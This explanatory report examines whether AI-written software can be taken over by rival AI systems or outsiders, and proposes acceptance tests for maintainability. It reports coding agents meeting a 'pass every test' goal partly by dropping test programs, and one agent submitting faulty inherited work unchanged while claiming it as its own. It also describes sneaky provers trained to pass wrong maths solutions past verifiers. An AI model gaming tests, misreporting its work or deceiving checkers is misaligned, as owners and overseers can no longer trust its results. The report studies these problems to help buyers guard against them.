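Even if the provider has deleted the session logs and retired the model, the utility still has its code and could give it to a different AI system. If that system could read, document or rewrite any program for a few dollars, no designer would be indispensable. This is the most serious objection to the worry about dependence on AI designers, because a provider's leverage depends on how much it costs the customer to switch.

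In the earlier example, switching providers cost the utility $150,000, including $90,000 for learning the code and rewriting parts of it. If a rival AI does that work for $2,000, the switching cost falls to $62,000, and the most the provider can charge above the rival's price over five years falls from $30,000 a year to $12,400. The provider keeps some leverage because the utility still faces the other $60,000, which covers live trials, running stations by hand and the risk of an accident.

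### A compiler that changed hands

The most direct test so far comes from EvoX Genesis, a system in which AI agents develop software in short sessions. An agent's conversation disappears when its session ends, and the next agent starts from the stored project, which holds the code, the tests and notes on how the parts of the program connect. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model GLM 5.2 used this system to build a C compiler. The project came to 105,420 lines, including notes, and took 137 hours and $763 in model charges.

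The researchers then gave the compiler to two sets of new agents. One set ran on GLM 5.2 again, and the other on DeepSeek V4 Flash, another company's model. Both sets worked without the original conversations and had the same instruction to finish the remaining work and pass every test.

| | GLM 5.2 continues | DeepSeek V4 Flash takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 22.0 hours | 17.1 hours |
| Agents started | 98 | 178 |
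| Tokens processed | 547 million | 911 million |
| Model charges | $168 | $7.49 |
| Lines at the end | 116,991 | 133,154 |
| Unit tests at the end (1,136 at the start) | 1,226 | 1,350 |
| Programs passed in the main external test set | 1,445 of 1,448 | 1,820 of 1,820 |

DeepSeek processed two thirds more text than GLM, but GLM's bill was 22 times higher because its tokens cost far more. On price alone, an owner of this compiler would have had no reason to stay with its designer.

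The pass rates, which seem to favour DeepSeek, come from different sets of tests. The inherited compiler had passed 1,558 of 1,870 test programs. An audit traced 190 of the 312 failures to a fault in the script that checked the output, so the compiler had been passing about 93 percent. DeepSeek's agents then removed 50 programs, some because they tested a processor that the compiler did not have to support and others because they needed features that it lacked. GLM's agents applied their own rules and kept only 1,448 programs. Agents told to pass every test can do so by repairing the compiler or by dropping tests, and both sets of agents did some of each. A separate suite of 220 programs stayed the same, but the compiler had already passed all of it at the start. Huang and colleagues ran each continuation only once, so a repeat might turn out differently.

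In the experiment, two models worked on GLM's code, which provides half of the comparison needed to measure how specific a design is to its designer. The other half would require GLM to take over a compiler built by DeepSeek. DeepSeek built one in a separate run, but Huang and colleagues did not try that handover.

This design was also unusually easy to take over because the C language has a public standard, the test programs come with expected outputs, and Genesis requires its agents to keep notes for whoever works on the design next. The utility's pump software has none of these advantages.

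### Rewriting the code instead

A successor that can't work with the old code may still be able to write a replacement. Huang and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrite part of MESA, a program that simulates how stars evolve, from Fortran into the newer language Rust. They compared the two versions on six calculations, such as a simplified nuclear reaction and a lookup of gas properties. The summary figures matched exactly in two cases and to within about three parts in a billion in the other four.

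Two much larger rewrites come from industry. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is GitHub's account of rebuilding the software that runs its Copilot coding agent.

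| Project | Size | Time | Model charges | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MESA modules | 139,414 lines of Fortran | 33 hours | $10.64 | Six calculations and 1,052 new unit tests |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 | About 60,000 existing tests |
| Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | Automated tests and human review |

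Rewriting Bun cost about 4,000 times as much per line of original code as rewriting MESA. Part of the difference must be the price of the models, but the two projects also had to meet very different standards. The MESA rewrite did not fully replace the original. Two of MESA's 13 modules contain a third of the Fortran lines, and their Rust versions include only selected functions. The rewrite also left out the parts of MESA that simulate whole stars.

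The MESA checks show how a comparison can miss an error. One of the six calculations tracks three chemical species, but its summary figure is only their sum. A mistake that turned too much of one species into another would not change that sum, so the project also tests each species separately. A comparison can also expose a weakness in the original code. One small discrepancy arose because the Fortran code rounded some intermediate values too coarsely. At higher precision, the Fortran result matched the Rust result to the last digit.

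For Bun, Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express the old code's patterns in Rust, and tried the resulting guide on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated the other files. Two other copies checked each translation for faults without seeing the translator's reasoning. Sumner monitored the process for most of the 11 days and corrected the instructions when something went wrong. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on either version.

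The new version passed every test on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

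GitHub rewrote its Copilot runtime in Rust piece by piece, making 128 sets of changes while it kept shipping releases, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub (2026) announced that by late August the command-line version ran on the new Rust code but kept its old interface. Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. Toub writes that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before coding agents.

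Both companies had people who knew the old software and a working version to compare with. An outside firm taking over the utility's code would have only the working version. People also wrote MESA and the first version of Bun, so neither rewrite tests how well a successor can work with a structure that an AI chose.

A faithful translation may not make the code easier to maintain. Sumner kept Bun's old structure so that the team could still find its way around the code. If a rival translated the utility's software in the same way, the pump logic would still be packed into one large number. To make that part easier to maintain, the rival would have to redesign it, and a redesign is harder to check file by file than a translation.

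Before these rewrites, the software researcher van Deursen wrote in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* that it was dangerously naive to expect a few engineers with AI to modernise a multi-million-line system within months. Bun and Copilot are smaller than that, but the speed of their rewrites makes the expectation look much less naive for software with good tests. In older organisations, translating the code may not be the slowest step, as the IRS found after converting its tax software to Java.

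### Work that only looks finished

Failing tests showed the compiler's new agents that work remained. A successor may instead inherit software that everybody believes is complete. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Residual* with 198 pieces of work that an earlier agent had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests. They came from 111 tasks in two benchmarks: DeepSWE, where agents change a code repository, and Terminal-Bench, where they work on a whole machine. Most were nearly right, and the median piece from DeepSWE already passed 98.4 percent of its hidden tests.

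Five other agents then received the original request and the inherited files, with no hint that anything was wrong. The researchers compared the agents' success with their success when they started the same tasks from scratch.

| Agent | DeepSWE, from scratch | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, from scratch | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
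| GLM 5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Inheriting the work cut success rates by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, although most of the job was already done. Li and colleagues attribute this to acceptance bias, meaning that the agents relied on the inherited work to decide what was left to do and did not check it against the request. In 59 to 88 percent of the failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. When the earlier agent had overlooked files that needed changing, its successors opened such files in 38 to 64 percent of runs but changed them in only 7 to 15 percent. The same agents changed them in 40 to 48 percent of runs when they started from scratch.

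In one run, Gemini inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which Gemini had passed when it started from scratch. It read the code, ran the visible tests, which all passed, and submitted the package unchanged. In its closing message, it claimed the work as its own.

Any agent could have discarded the inherited DeepSWE code and started again, but none did. GPT-6 Sol most often identified the defect and tried to repair it, doing so in 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined. Gemini, GLM and Qwen each did so in at most two of 30. GPT-6 Sol still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, so it often failed to fix the faults it noticed.

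These results make a takeover look less reliable without showing that the original designer would do better. Li and colleagues did not test whether an agent is any more likely to look for faults in its own finished work, and the earlier experiments on hidden faults suggest that it wouldn't be. The benchmark also consists entirely of faulty work, so an owner can't use it to estimate how often a takeover will go wrong. The five agents did not include the strongest models on sale, which may be more careful.

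### When a takeover is cheap

The difference between the compiler and SWE-Residual lies mainly in what the successor could check. After the correction to the test script, 122 test programs still failed on the compiler, and each gave the new agents somewhere to start. In SWE-Residual, the visible tests gave the agents little reason to look further. Together with the rewrites and the handover experiments, these cases suggest three conditions for a cheap takeover:

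- The successor has tests that cover the behaviour the owner needs, or a trustworthy version to compare with.
- It has all the files, including test data, build instructions and any tools that produced part of the design.
- It is about as capable as the designer.

The utility can check existing behaviour against more than its 400 simulated situations. A rival could feed two years of sensor readings to both the old software and a rewritten version, and compare the commands they send to the pumps. This would catch differences in any situation that had come up, but not in a flood or sensor fault that the stations had never had.

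Comparing the new version with the old software also cannot test the change that the utility needs, because the old software has never controlled a variable-speed pump. This was mostly not a problem for the MESA, Bun and Copilot rewrites, because they were meant to keep the software's behaviour the same.

Missing files also make a takeover more expensive. In all the successful cases, the successors could read everything, but the utility's provider may have kept the simulation that produced the table of 3,000 numbers. The utility would then have to pay for a new survey of its pipes, and better models would do little to reduce that cost.

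The condition on ability fails when the designer is the strongest system available. None of the takeovers described here tested a clearly weaker successor on a top designer's finished work, but Ganz and colleagues found on single tasks that weaker models recovered only part of the gap when they took over from files alone. An owner can sometimes wait for rivals to catch up. Suppose rivals take nine months to reach the designer's present ability. If the pump software goes unchanged for two years, several of them should be able to handle it by then. But if the provider's newest model revises the software every month, the latest code may always be nine months ahead of what rivals can handle. This lag matters only if the code requires that much ability, and a pump controller written as a few named states would not.

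An easy takeover also has to be repeatable, because the successor becomes the new designer. After 17 hours, DeepSeek had added nearly 28,000 lines to GLM's compiler, which the next successor would also have to deal with. The owner would need the same tests, files and choice of rival systems for that takeover.

### Depending on AI in general

When one AI system replaces another, the owner no longer depends on a particular designer but still depends on having some capable AI. That dependence is usually milder, because several providers compete to sell similar services, but *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* points out that it still has drawbacks. The owner pays for every change at whatever the provider then charges per token, and an outside provider sees the owner's source code and the business rules in it. A utility that has three AI systems bid for its maintenance may have to show all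 three how its pumping stations work.

The scale of AI-written software can make it impractical for people to take over. *Harness Engineering* describes a repository that OpenAI's agents built from nothing. After five months it held about a million lines of code, and the team directing the agents had started with three engineers. If every coding agent became unavailable, each of those three would be responsible for about 330,000 lines they had not written. By comparison, Sumner estimated that three engineers who already knew Bun's half-million lines would need about a year to translate it by hand.

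Copilot customers lost a model at short notice on 12 June 2026, when GitHub suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in all its Copilot products after an announcement by Anthropic. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, attributes the model's absence to US export controls. Sumner had used a pre-release version of the model for much of the Bun rewrite. The other Claude models remained available in Copilot, so customers could keep working.

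A second provider protects an owner well only against failures that the two providers don't share. Suppose each provider is unavailable 2 percent of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down only 0.04 percent of the time. If half of each provider's outages have a common cause, such as a new export rule or a failure at a data centre that both use, both are down about 1 percent of the time. Competition also can't protect the utility from higher prices when costs rise for every provider. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* treats this dependence as a national question too, arguing that control over the means of producing software becomes strategic as AI takes over more of the work.

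An owner can reduce this dependence by keeping a model on its own machines. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* cautions that open models lag behind the best commercial ones, and that the owner still relies on a vendor for improvements. But maintenance doesn't always need the best model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which took over the compiler for $7.49, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Nobody can withdraw a copy the utility already has, but the utility would need suitable hardware and at least one engineer who could tell when the model's changes were wrong.

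## How maintainability by others can be made a condition of acceptance

The utility accepted its pump software after testing it in 400 simulated situations and for two weeks at a live station, but the tests never required an outsider to change the software. A buyer who wants to know whether others can maintain a design can compute a score from its code, require documentation, or watch an outsider work on it. The last option gives the best evidence but costs the most, and a small trial is weaker evidence than it seems.

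### Scores computed from the code

The international standard ISO/IEC 5055 defines scores for the security, reliability, performance efficiency and maintainability of software, according to CISQ's *Software Quality Standards*, a guide from the industry consortium that developed the scores. A scanning program can compute them by counting patterns in the source code that experts consider dangerous or costly. Dividing each count by the size of the software makes large and small programs comparable.

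The draft of the standard, ISO/IEC (2020), lists 29 weaknesses under maintainability, including copied code, code that can never run, modules that depend on each other in a circle, and functions with too many branches or inputs. According to ISO/IEC (2021), buyers used measures like these in outsourcing contracts before an international standard existed.

CISQ (2023) offers sample contract terms. The supplier delivers the source code, and the client has ten business days to accept or reject it. If the client does neither in that time, the code counts as accepted. Code that breaks any rule marked as critical fails automatically. The supplier must then correct it for free, and the client may end the contract if repeated attempts fail.

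The terms also make up to 10 percent of the supplier's bill depend on the scores. In an example with a $1 million bill, $100,000 is at stake, including $10,000 for maintainability. The supplier introduces 15 new maintainability violations and exceeds the permitted density, so it loses $5,000. CISQ offers these weights only as an illustration. For the pump software, which cost $300,000 to build, the same weights would put $3,000 at stake for maintainability, while an unreadable design could add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of replacing the designer.

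A complexity score would flag a control function that had grown to 240 lines. It would probably miss the pump logic packed into one large number, and might even rate it better than conventional named states, because arithmetic has fewer branches. It also can't show that nobody recorded the reason for the 47-second pause. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity did not predict which code would cause the next agent to fail. Still, scans are easy to repeat after every change, so they make a useful first filter.

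### Required documents

A contract can list the documents that must arrive with the design, as military buyers do for technical data packages, and someone can then check the delivery against the list. At the utility, this check would have shown before the final payment that the simulation behind the pump table was missing.

It is much harder to tell by reading whether the documents are sufficient or true. A clear explanation of the 47-second pause may be wrong, and complete notes on the large number don't make it quick to work with.

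| Problem in the utility's software | Score from the code | Required documents | Outsider's demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overgrown control function | Catches it | Miss it | Catches it if a task involves that function |
| Pump logic in one large number | Probably misses it | Miss it | Catches it |
| Unexplained 47-second pause | Misses it | Catch a missing reason but not a false one | Catches it only if a task depends on the reason |
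| Pump table without its simulation | Misses it | Catch it if the simulation is on the list | Catches it if a task needs a new table |

### Maintainability demonstrations in defence

A radar can meet every performance requirement and still take a day to repair. The US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-471A, *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (1973), therefore describes how to measure repair times before accepting equipment.

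The contractor first works out which repairs the equipment will need and how often. The test team then randomly draws a pool of repairs at least four times as large as the test, and picks the test tasks from it immediately before the test starts. Repairs for common failures get more places. In the standard's radar example, the test uses 50 repairs from a pool of 200. One group of repairs covers 17.7 percent of expected failures, so it gets 35 places in the pool and 9 in the test.

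The team then breaks the equipment, for instance by fitting a faulty part, shorting a circuit or misaligning a component. The technician may not watch, and the team has to hide any sign of its work. It also keeps spare parts, tools and manuals out of sight, because a visible spare part would reveal the fault. The technicians are normally military or civil service staff with the same training and skills as the people who will maintain the equipment in service. The team records how long each repair takes.

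The standard treats some of a technician's difficulties as the contractor's fault. If a manual is inadequate, the technician stops the task and repeats it once the manual has been corrected. If a technician damages the equipment because the design made the mistake easy, for example with connectors that fit in each other's sockets, the extra repair time counts against the contractor until the contractor corrects the problem.

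To decide whether the equipment passes, the buyer compares the average repair time with a limit. Suppose the contract asks for an average of μ₀ = 30 minutes and the buyer could not tolerate μ₁ = 45 minutes. Individual repairs vary with a standard deviation σ, and the test includes n of them. The limit C has to satisfy

μ₀ + z_α σ/√n = C = μ₁ − z_β σ/√n,

where z_α reflects the risk of rejecting equipment that really averages 30 minutes, and z_β the risk of accepting equipment that really averages 45. Solving for n gives

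n = ((z_α + z_β) σ / (μ₁ − μ₀))².

If both risks are 10 percent, each z is 1.28. With σ = 30 minutes, the test needs 27 repairs, and the buyer rejects equipment whose repair time averages more than about 37.5 minutes. The standard sets a minimum of 30 repairs for this kind of test. Distinguishing an average of 30 minutes from one of 37.5, rather than from one of 45, would take about 105 repairs.

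When a demonstration uses a fixed number of repairs, lowering the risk of accepting a bad system raises the risk of rejecting a good one. *Maintainability Demonstration Plans*, part of the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, calls accepting a bad system the worse mistake in most engineering situations, because it leads to higher support costs in service. The manual reprints its test methods from the US Department of Defense's *Designing and Developing Maintainable Products and Systems, Volume I* (MIL-HDBK-470A, 1997). That handbook is for guidance only, so a buyer who wants a demonstration has to write it into the contract.

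These procedures need some changes to suit AI-written software. They apply to hardware and test whether a technician can find and fix a fault, but the utility also needs to know whether an outsider can adapt and extend the software. The contractor writes the test plan, subject to the buyer's approval, which gives the provider too much influence over the test if the provider profits from being hard to replace.

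### Building a takeover test

A takeover test is an acceptance test in which an outsider must make real changes to the design without access to the designer. The utility could build one in nine steps.

1. *Choose the successor.* The utility should test whoever it would call if the designer disappeared. That might be an outside firm's engineers, a rival AI system, or a small model on the utility's own machines. People are slow and expensive, so the utility could give every task to a rival AI and a few of the same tasks to people.
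2. *Hand over only the delivered package.* The successor receives the code, tests, documents and tools on a clean computer. If the software won't build there because a password or library is missing, the design fails before the first task.
3. *Bar contact with the designer.* The successor can't put questions to the provider or use the designer's model. It can read the session logs only if they are part of the package.
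4. *Draw tasks that the designer has not seen.* Someone independent of the provider outlines 80 plausible changes, based on the utility's equipment plans and on what other utilities have had to change. They should include hidden faults to repair, new equipment to support and new functions to add. After the provider delivers the final package, the utility draws 20 of them at random. The independent writer then prepares hidden tests for those 20.
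5. *Have the designer do the same tasks.* This gives a baseline. If the provider holds session records that are not in the package, the designer should do the tasks twice, with and without them. Any improvement with the records shows the value of what the provider has kept.
6. *Score success, cost and broken functions.* A task counts as complete only if its hidden tests pass and all earlier tests still pass, which is also how Patel and colleagues scored their agents. The utility also records what each task cost and whether the successor broke an old function without noticing.
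7. *Set limits on both the outsider's result and the gap.* The utility has to do this before the test starts.
8. *Repeat the test after major changes.* The software that matters is the version now running the pumps.
9. *Fix the remedy for failure.* The contract has to state what happens if the design fails.

The writer in step 4 should check that every hidden test fails on the delivered software, because otherwise a successor may get credit for work the designer had already done. In the handover experiment by KC and Budathoki, successors that received only the files ended with a working solution in 34 to 46 percent of all cases, but in only 14 to 24 percent of the cases where work remained to be done.

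The limits in step 7 guard against different failures. If the utility checked only the gap between the outsider and the designer, it could accept software that neither can change, and the provider could pass by letting its designer do badly. If it checked only the outsider's success rate, it could accept software that the outsider can change only at 45 times the designer's price. Both maintainers would also have to work on a conventional program, to show how much of the gap comes from general ability and cheap AI labour rather than the design.

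For the last step, the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Maintainability Demonstration* recommends that the contract set out the consequences of failure, and that the test plan set out the rules for retests and how design changes will be funded. The utility could require the provider to correct the software at its own expense and submit it to a second test with new tasks. After a second failure, the utility could reject the software or accept it at a lower price. The reduction should roughly equal the extra cost of replacing the designer, which is far more than the $3,000 that CISQ's sample weights would allow. A ten-day deadline for rejection would also be too short for such a test.

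### What 20 tasks can show

Suppose an outsider completes 15 of the 20 tasks, or 75 percent. A different draw of tasks might have given a different result. A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed one reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

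If an outsider completes 15 out of 20 tasks, the interval runs from about 53 to 89 percent, so they might fail at nearly half of future changes or at only one in nine. If they complete 60 out of 80, the observed rate is still 75 percent, but the interval narrows to between 65 and 83 percent.

Say the utility wants outsiders to be able to handle at least 60 percent of changes. A result of 60 out of 80 is good evidence that they can, because the whole interval lies above 60 percent, but the interval for 15 out of 20 extends below it. To get the whole interval above 60 percent, the outsider would have to complete at least 17 tasks out of 20, or 57 out of 80. The table shows how often designs would pass under different rules.

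| Rule for passing | Chance of passing if outsiders can really do 60% of changes | Chance of passing if outsiders can really do 75% of changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 15 of 20 | 13% | 62% |
| At least 17 of 20 | 2% | 23% |
| At least 57 of 80 | 2% | 82% |

If the test has 20 tasks, a rule strict enough to keep out poor designs also rejects 77 percent of good ones, and a provider that had done good work would rightly object. With 80 tasks, the utility can be equally strict and still pass four out of five good designs.

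The gap is also uncertain when there are few tasks. Suppose the designer completes 18 of the 20 tasks and the outsider 15, with four completed only by the designer and one only by the outsider. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). With 80 tasks and the same proportions, only the designer completes 16 and only the outsider completes 4, a split so uneven that it would occur by chance only about once in 85 tests.

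Rare accidents are even harder to rule out. If the outsider breaks no old functions in 20 tasks, the true rate of breakage could be as high as 14 percent. After 80 tasks without a breakage, that upper limit falls to just under 4 percent, which may still be too high for software that controls a town's water. The utility would need to run its usual trials on live pumps after any change, no matter who made it.

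### What the test costs

The utility can estimate the price of a test from three figures. Suppose it costs $500 to write a task and its hidden tests, $1,500 for an engineer to attempt it, and $20 for an AI system to attempt it.

| Test | Writing the tasks | Successor's work | Designer's work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tasks, people as successor | $10,000 | $30,000 | $400 | $40,400 |
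| 80 tasks, people as successor | $40,000 | $120,000 | $1,600 | $161,600 |
| 80 tasks, rival AI as successor | $40,000 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $43,200 |

Testing 80 tasks with people would cost more than the $150,000 that the utility would pay to switch providers in the earlier example. Testing them with a rival AI would cost only a little more than testing 20 with people, and nearly all of that money would go to writing the tasks. Adding ten attempts by engineers would cost $15,000 and bring the total to $58,200, about 8 percent of the $700,000 cost of building the software and maintaining it for five years.

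Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often people succeed. Even with 75 people extending inherited code, Borg and colleagues could reliably detect only a large effect. But ten attempts may show that engineers get stuck on something the rival AI handles easily.

Running the rival AI four times on the same 20 tasks would not replace 80 different tasks, because repeated runs show how much the AI's own performance varies but nothing about changes that the sample left out. A better way to save money is to test in stages. According to the British manual, such sequential tests can need far fewer tasks if the buyer already has a good idea of the result. The utility could reject a design after 20 tasks if the outsider had completed only 8, since a design that outsiders can change 75 percent of the time would almost never produce such a low score. To pass a design early, the utility would need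 a stricter limit than usual, because each additional check of the results is another opportunity for a poor design to pass by chance.

### Regenerating opaque hardware

Change tasks like these don't suit the metal shapes in a wireless chip, because an owner whose needs change replaces the chip. The outsider should instead try to regenerate the part from a deposit containing its specification and the whole design tool, including the trained network.

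The outsider could start by producing a new shape that meets the existing specification, though it need not match the old shape. For the next task, the owner picks a random frequency band from the range the network is supposed to cover. The hardest task changes the thickness of an insulating layer, which may require the outsider to run new simulations and retrain the network.

An independent simulator should check the results, because the network could miss its own errors. Manufacturing every design would be too expensive, but the owner should have at least one made and then measure it. The measurements have to cover the conditions in which the part will work, including temperature, since changes in temperature disrupted Thompson's evolved circuit.

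The same approach works for the utility's pump table. The outsider replaces one pump in the simulation with a variable-speed model, runs the search again, and tests the new table in situations the search did not use. A package without the simulation fails immediately. No one appears to have published an acceptance test based on regeneration, so buyers have no established pass rates to copy. If a rival can design a substitute from the specification alone, the owner may not need to test the tools.

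### How the test can go wrong

The designer may guess the test tasks in advance. Any competent designer of pump software can predict that the utility will someday buy a different pump, and could make that change easy while leaving the rest of the code obscure. Drawing the tasks at random after delivery helps only if the pool is broad. The pool must also be large enough for several tests, because the provider will fix whatever caused a failure, and a retest on the same tasks would mostly show that it had fixed those problems. A pool of 80 tasks allows four tests of 20 without repeating any.

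False documents are harder to catch. Suppose the notes explain that the 47-second pause protects the old pump's motor, when it protects a weak water main. An outsider adding a new pump with its own motor protection would sensibly remove the pause. If the person who wrote the hidden tests had relied on the same notes, the change would pass, and the outsider would get credit for work that could burst the main. The utility therefore has to check some documented facts against other evidence, such as its maintenance records or a pressure measurement. The outsider could also do some tasks without the explanatory notes. If it does as well or better without them, the notes are useless or misleading.

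A successor may depend on the designer without the utility knowing. A rival maintenance firm could build its product on the designer's model, or its engineers could consult that model during the test. Passing the test would then show only that someone else can use the designer, which is little help if the provider retires it. To prevent this, the successor should work on a computer that can reach only approved services, and the firm should disclose which models it uses. The clearest evidence of independence comes from testing an open-weight model on the utility's own hardware. It doesn't matter if that model learned some of the designer's habits from training on its output, because the utility's copy would retain them.

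Finally, a design can pass and then deteriorate as its designer keeps extending it. Orlanski and colleagues found this pattern in most agents' code. The utility could scan the code after every change and test it every year by giving a rival AI 20 new tasks. At the prices above, each test would cost about $10,800, including the designer's baseline. It would miss a gradual decline of a few percentage points but would probably catch a fall from 75 to 40 percent.

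### What legibility costs

A provider may object that code others can follow will work less well. The best-known evidence for this comes from mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve school maths problems in a way that a weaker model could check. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot errors.

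The method trains two models in turn. The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as likely correct, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates the same way. The next verifier trains on these deceptive solutions, so the same tricks stop working and the prover has to look for others.

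In theory, the process ends with two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. In practice, the researchers expected only to approximate these properties.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model trained this way as when checking less optimised ones. Training against a verifier model kept the solutions easy for people to check but achieved only half the accuracy gain of rewarding correctness alone, a loss the paper calls the legibility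 tax.

The sneaky prover also shows why the utility should not trust documentation just because it reads well. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky prover's.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) suggests that much of this tax can be avoided by splitting the prover into two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer.

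| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The study used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee also caution that the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

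A provider could apply the same idea to software by letting the designer write any code that passes the tests, then having another model rewrite it in a conventional style. But a maths translation only has to preserve one answer, whereas rewritten pump software has to behave the same in every situation. Also, a reader who can check that a program is correct may not be able to change it. Neither study measured a successor's success rate or anything similar.

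No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured the cost of making code easier for outsiders to maintain. The closest results are mixed. In the experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved fewer stages when told to avoid bad habits, whereas the MiMo models that were also rewarded for clean code during training passed more tests. A buyer can get a better answer for its own case by asking bidders to quote for the same software with and without a takeover test. The difference is the price of maintainability, which the buyer can compare with the switching cost it avoids.

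### When to accept a design that nobody else can maintain

CISQ's sample terms let the client accept code that breaks the rules for any reason, including a need to release the product quickly. Accepting such code can be sensible when the design is cheap to replace. Suppose the utility wants a web page that shows reservoir levels to the public. An AI system can build it from a written specification for $3,000, and the utility expects to change it twice in the next three years. Even if each change requires a complete rebuild, the two changes would cost $6,000, so spending $40,000 to find out whether outsiders can edit the old version would make no sense.

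This reasoning holds only if the owner can replace the design. The owner needs a current specification, tests that cover the behaviour it relies on, and a way to get its data out. It must also be able to do without the design while it is being replaced. The public can do without a web page for a day, but the pumps can't stop while someone builds new control software. An owner in doubt can ask a rival to build a replacement from the specification once, which is a cheaper test than a full takeover.

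A short life is another good reason to waive the full test. A program that copies old sensor records into a new database over a weekend will never need maintenance, as long as someone checks the copied records. Temporary software often stays in use, though, so the utility can accept the program with an expiry date, after which it must either retire the program or put it through the test.

An emergency may justify an exception even for the pump controls. If a pump fails and the designer can restore the water supply within an hour with code that nobody else understands, the utility should use that code. It should then withhold part of the payment until the provider replaces the emergency code with a version that an outsider has successfully changed.
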